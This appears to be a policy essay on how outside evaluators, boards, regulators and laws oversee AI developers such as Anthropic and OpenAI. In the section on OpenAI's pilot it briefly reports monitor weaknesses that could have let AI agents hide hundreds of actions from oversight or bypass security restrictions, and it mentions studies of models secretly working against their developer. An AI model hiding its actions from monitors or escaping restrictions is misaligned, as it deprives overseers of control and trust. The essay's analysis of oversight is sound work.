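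Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the most limited. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR has similar publication rights and much more access.

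Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

This right to comment changes what readers can infer from a report. Suppose that in 30% of reviews the company removes something that would alter a reader's view of the risk. If evaluators may not mention redactions, a reader who sees no obvious gaps should still assume a 30% chance that something important is missing. If evaluators may mention them and reliably do, that chance falls to almost zero when they raise no complaint.

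### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that evaluators would publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

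The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Some of this fear is reasonable, since the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can also help a competitor copy the model.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

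More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and for protection from retaliation. Reuters was also asking questions, and Amodei had made his promise in public. Any of these could have influenced Anthropic, but the evaluators got better terms by bargaining before they started work, when walking away would still have embarrassed the company. They will have less leverage once they have spent months on an assessment they can't finish without the company's permission.

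### What OpenAI's pilot kept private

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

External evaluators found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another might have let coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions.

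OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. This is some of the best evidence so far that outside evaluators have changed what an AI developer does, because the weaknesses were new to the company and the fixes match the findings. However, METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was also already expanding the system while they were there, so its own staff might have found some of the weaknesses later.

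OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to independently disclose those redactions. A reader of the summary is therefore like the reader who still has to allow for a 30% chance of a missing finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

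In their report on the Hugging Face attack, the researchers were more open about its limits. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

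METR and Redwood also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls while they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This concern is sensible, and few overseers would admit to it. But absorption can begin this way even if nobody persuades or threatens the evaluator, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording of each report.

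### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks evaluating OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

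Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

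An employee's tip could still help Apollo decide which training run to examine. But an employee who knows that OpenAI will hear of the conversation may never give the tip, especially a few weeks after the company dismissed three researchers over their contacts with outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

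Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams. Assessors picked this way might be lenient from the start, like directors chosen for their agreeableness.

None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz noted. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, would come closest, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release models.

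### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than outsiders do, so it helps to have someone on the premises. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The two arrangements differ in the rules that most affected oversight in other settings.

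| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | A public agency | Anthropic, if METR agrees | Anthropic, if Accenture agrees |
| Who pays | The agency, partly from fees that banks must pay | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Who decides on rotation | The agency | METR and Anthropic, with no legal requirement | Accenture and Anthropic, with no legal requirement |
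| Who can end the work | The agency, but not the bank | Either side, within their agreement | Either side, within their agreement |
| Who can order changes | The agency | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the public learns | Very little about individual banks | METR's findings, with redactions | Still unsettled in September 2026 |

METR seems the least financially dependent on developers. It accepts no compensation from them and is funded by donations, although they give it free use of their models. Accenture, a consulting firm, is less independent because Anthropic will pay for its evaluations, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will carry out. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). A central fund of that kind paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture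 on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. An investment that large would make it costly for Accenture to fall out with its main client.

The larger difference is that an AI developer can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement, whereas a bank can't dismiss an examiner it dislikes. The rules that developers discussed to protect their secrets would also limit evaluators' other options. An evaluator who can't work at OpenAI while embedded at Anthropic depends more heavily on Anthropic.

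The volume of documents can also limit external evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents that employee-level access gives them. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack faced this problem and left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

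METR can tell the public what it finds, which gives it one advantage over a bank examiner. Examiners keep their reports on individual banks confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run. But an examiner's agency can order a bank to fix a serious fault, while METR can only publish and hope that customers, employees or politicians react.

The experience of bank examiners suggests that independent appointment and pay don't protect an overseer who works every day among the people she oversees and needs their help. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. In 2009 he reported that its examiners were too deferential, partly because they depended on the banks' cooperation for information. The banks did not choose these examiners or pay them directly, and could not dismiss them. Carmen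 Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, later claimed that the New York Fed had fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

By that standard METR is at risk, because it reviewed Anthropic's work at least five times in the year before the new arrangement. Factory auditors who returned to the same site reported fewer violations. METR's published reviews of Anthropic show no obvious softening so far, even though METR needs the company's goodwill. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automating AI research. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size, framing and level of detail of a survey of model use that the report relied on.

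### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR's largest report on Anthropic so far, about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, appeared on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. This work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so it does not test the new publication terms.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing.

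Readers could check little of this, because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. METR said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore learned that METR saw no bottlenecks but could not read its reasons.

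Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk that worried METR. He may well be right, but withholding the causes also suits Anthropic commercially, as he acknowledged by calling the information "commercially sensitive". Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

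McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, along with new safety measures and an account of where it stood against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who had not worked on the report, thought Anthropic had already passed the policy's point of "dramatic acceleration". If the company agrees and then gives up something valuable to follow its policy, METR can fairly claim to have changed its conduct. So far the report has given outsiders new information and led the company to promise a response.

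### Meta's Oversight Board

The AI evaluators have been working for only months, whereas Meta's Oversight Board has been deciding cases since January 2021. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to rule on disputes over posts on its platforms. The company chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other early members with them. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Meta funds the board through a trust. It can't take that money back, but it decides whether to add more. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases.

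When the Oversight Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

A 2023 case shows the difference between the board's power to order the removal of a post and its power to recommend other action. The board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him, so it kept control over what a powerful user could do next.

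Many recommendations have had more success. In December 2022 the board made 32 about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta agreed to adopt 11 in full and 15 in part. The board had earlier complained that Meta had not been frank about the programme. Although the board had binding powers, it had relied on leaked documents published by a newspaper to learn the programme's scale and what to ask about it.

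The Oversight Board reported in December 2025 that Meta had carried out or was working on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. The board based this figure largely on what Meta published or told it. The figure also gives every recommendation the same weight. Meta could therefore score 75% without giving up anything important to it, by accepting 75 requests for clearer wording and refusing 25 that would have driven users away.

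The board had the least influence over Meta's major policy decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside the company's normal procedure. The board could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but under new rules it had not helped to write.

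One encouraging part of this record is that Meta, which created the overseer, has obeyed its binding rulings for years, including ones it disliked. But these rulings are unusually easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a post is still online. If an AI evaluator asked a developer to stop training a model in a certain way, only people inside the company would know whether it had complied.

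### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

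On paper, this gives Europe's regulator most of what METR lacks. A developer can't choose which agency examines it and can be fined for refusing. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so much of it may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

A new head of the AI Office could decide, almost alone, which companies receive the first questions and which risks the staff examine. She could also influence how strictly the office interprets the code of practice that many developers have signed. The code asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but people disagree about whether that means letting evaluators send questions to a model or showing them its internal workings.

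The Commission has to adopt any fine or withdrawal. The company has a right to respond first, and can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. To win an appeal, the office needs engineers who can show that a model is dangerous or that a company's tests are inadequate, and it competes for those engineers with the companies it supervises.

The powers to fine are too new to judge by results. The Commission's experience with online platforms suggests that the first contested case could take a long time. It opened proceedings against the platform X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time, and the model in dispute might no longer be on sale when the Commission decided.

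### State laws and California's lawsuit

California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As signed, the law did not require outside audits, but developers have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models.

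The law can therefore make a company's promises enforceable without specifying what the company must promise. If a developer's published framework commits it to stop training under certain conditions and the developer continues anyway, the attorney general can sue. If the developer first removes the commitment from the framework, the attorney general may have nothing to enforce. Anthropic made this kind of change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

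In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. An attorney general can bring a case like this alone, and a newly elected one could drop it. Whether the suit changes OpenAI's conduct depends on lawyers and experts who can prove what happened, and on a judge.

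The lawsuit could still affect the company before any ruling. Each side in an American civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other, so California's lawyers may see internal messages that OpenAI's invited assessors can't. Managers who expect this might become more careful about safety, or only about what they write down.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page text includes independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work or what they may see. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

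An official in charge of such an accord could ask the companies what they had done and embarrass those that had done little, but she couldn't fine them or force them to hand over documents. Her influence would depend on whether the companies feared displeasing the president, and it might vanish if he lost interest.

The accord seems to have had some effect. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. But Sam Altman had already publicly promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention that promise. A vague agreement with the government can help a company retreat from a more specific promise, because the company can meet the weaker standard and still say it has kept its commitments.

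### A draft bill with a brake that is hard to pull

In autumn 2026 critics obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained that the bill would let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model, but only if the secretary of commerce personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would need to establish an imminent risk, explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the regulator's expertise.

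A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. To stop a training run for a year, it would need nine orders in a row. If each application had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of winning all nine would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%. That figure is too low, because a judge who was convinced by one application would probably be convinced by the next. But the company could use each 45-day period to change something about the model and argue that the danger had passed.

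The danger would also have to be "present or impending", and Wiblin thinks it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would qualify. The risk of losing control of AI may not look imminent until it is too late to stop, and the companies' own researchers disagree about how large the risk is. A regulator required to say when and how the catastrophe would occur may have to wait for evidence that only the company can supply.

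Wiblin mainly objects that the draft would let only one federal agency and one court stop a developer, and seems meant to take that power away from the states. The draft would also prevent states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. According to Wiblin, this would undo most of the leading AI laws that California, Illinois and New York have passed. The draft also lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk among the powers to remove, although the leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law.

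A new commerce secretary could therefore prevent all stop orders by never signing one, but she couldn't issue one alone. The imbalance was similar but less extreme at the SEC, where new leaders could drop cases within weeks but needed years and skilled staff to build them. A president who opposed a stop order could also dismiss the secretary before she signed it.

A reasonable argument for strict tests is that officials hostile to a company might use a looser power to extract political concessions from it while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. Wiblin accepts this risk in the case of Anthropic, which had clashed repeatedly with the Trump administration. To address it, he would leave the states free to act, or at least let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. One reluctant official could then no longer block every case, but judges would also have to deal with more weak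 or politically motivated ones.

Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had criticised Anthropic over the bill. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting California's law. He also conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and attributed this to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the provisions on state law. When Wiblin wrote, it had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and require that developers be able to shut their models down, but not to let states halt a model themselves.
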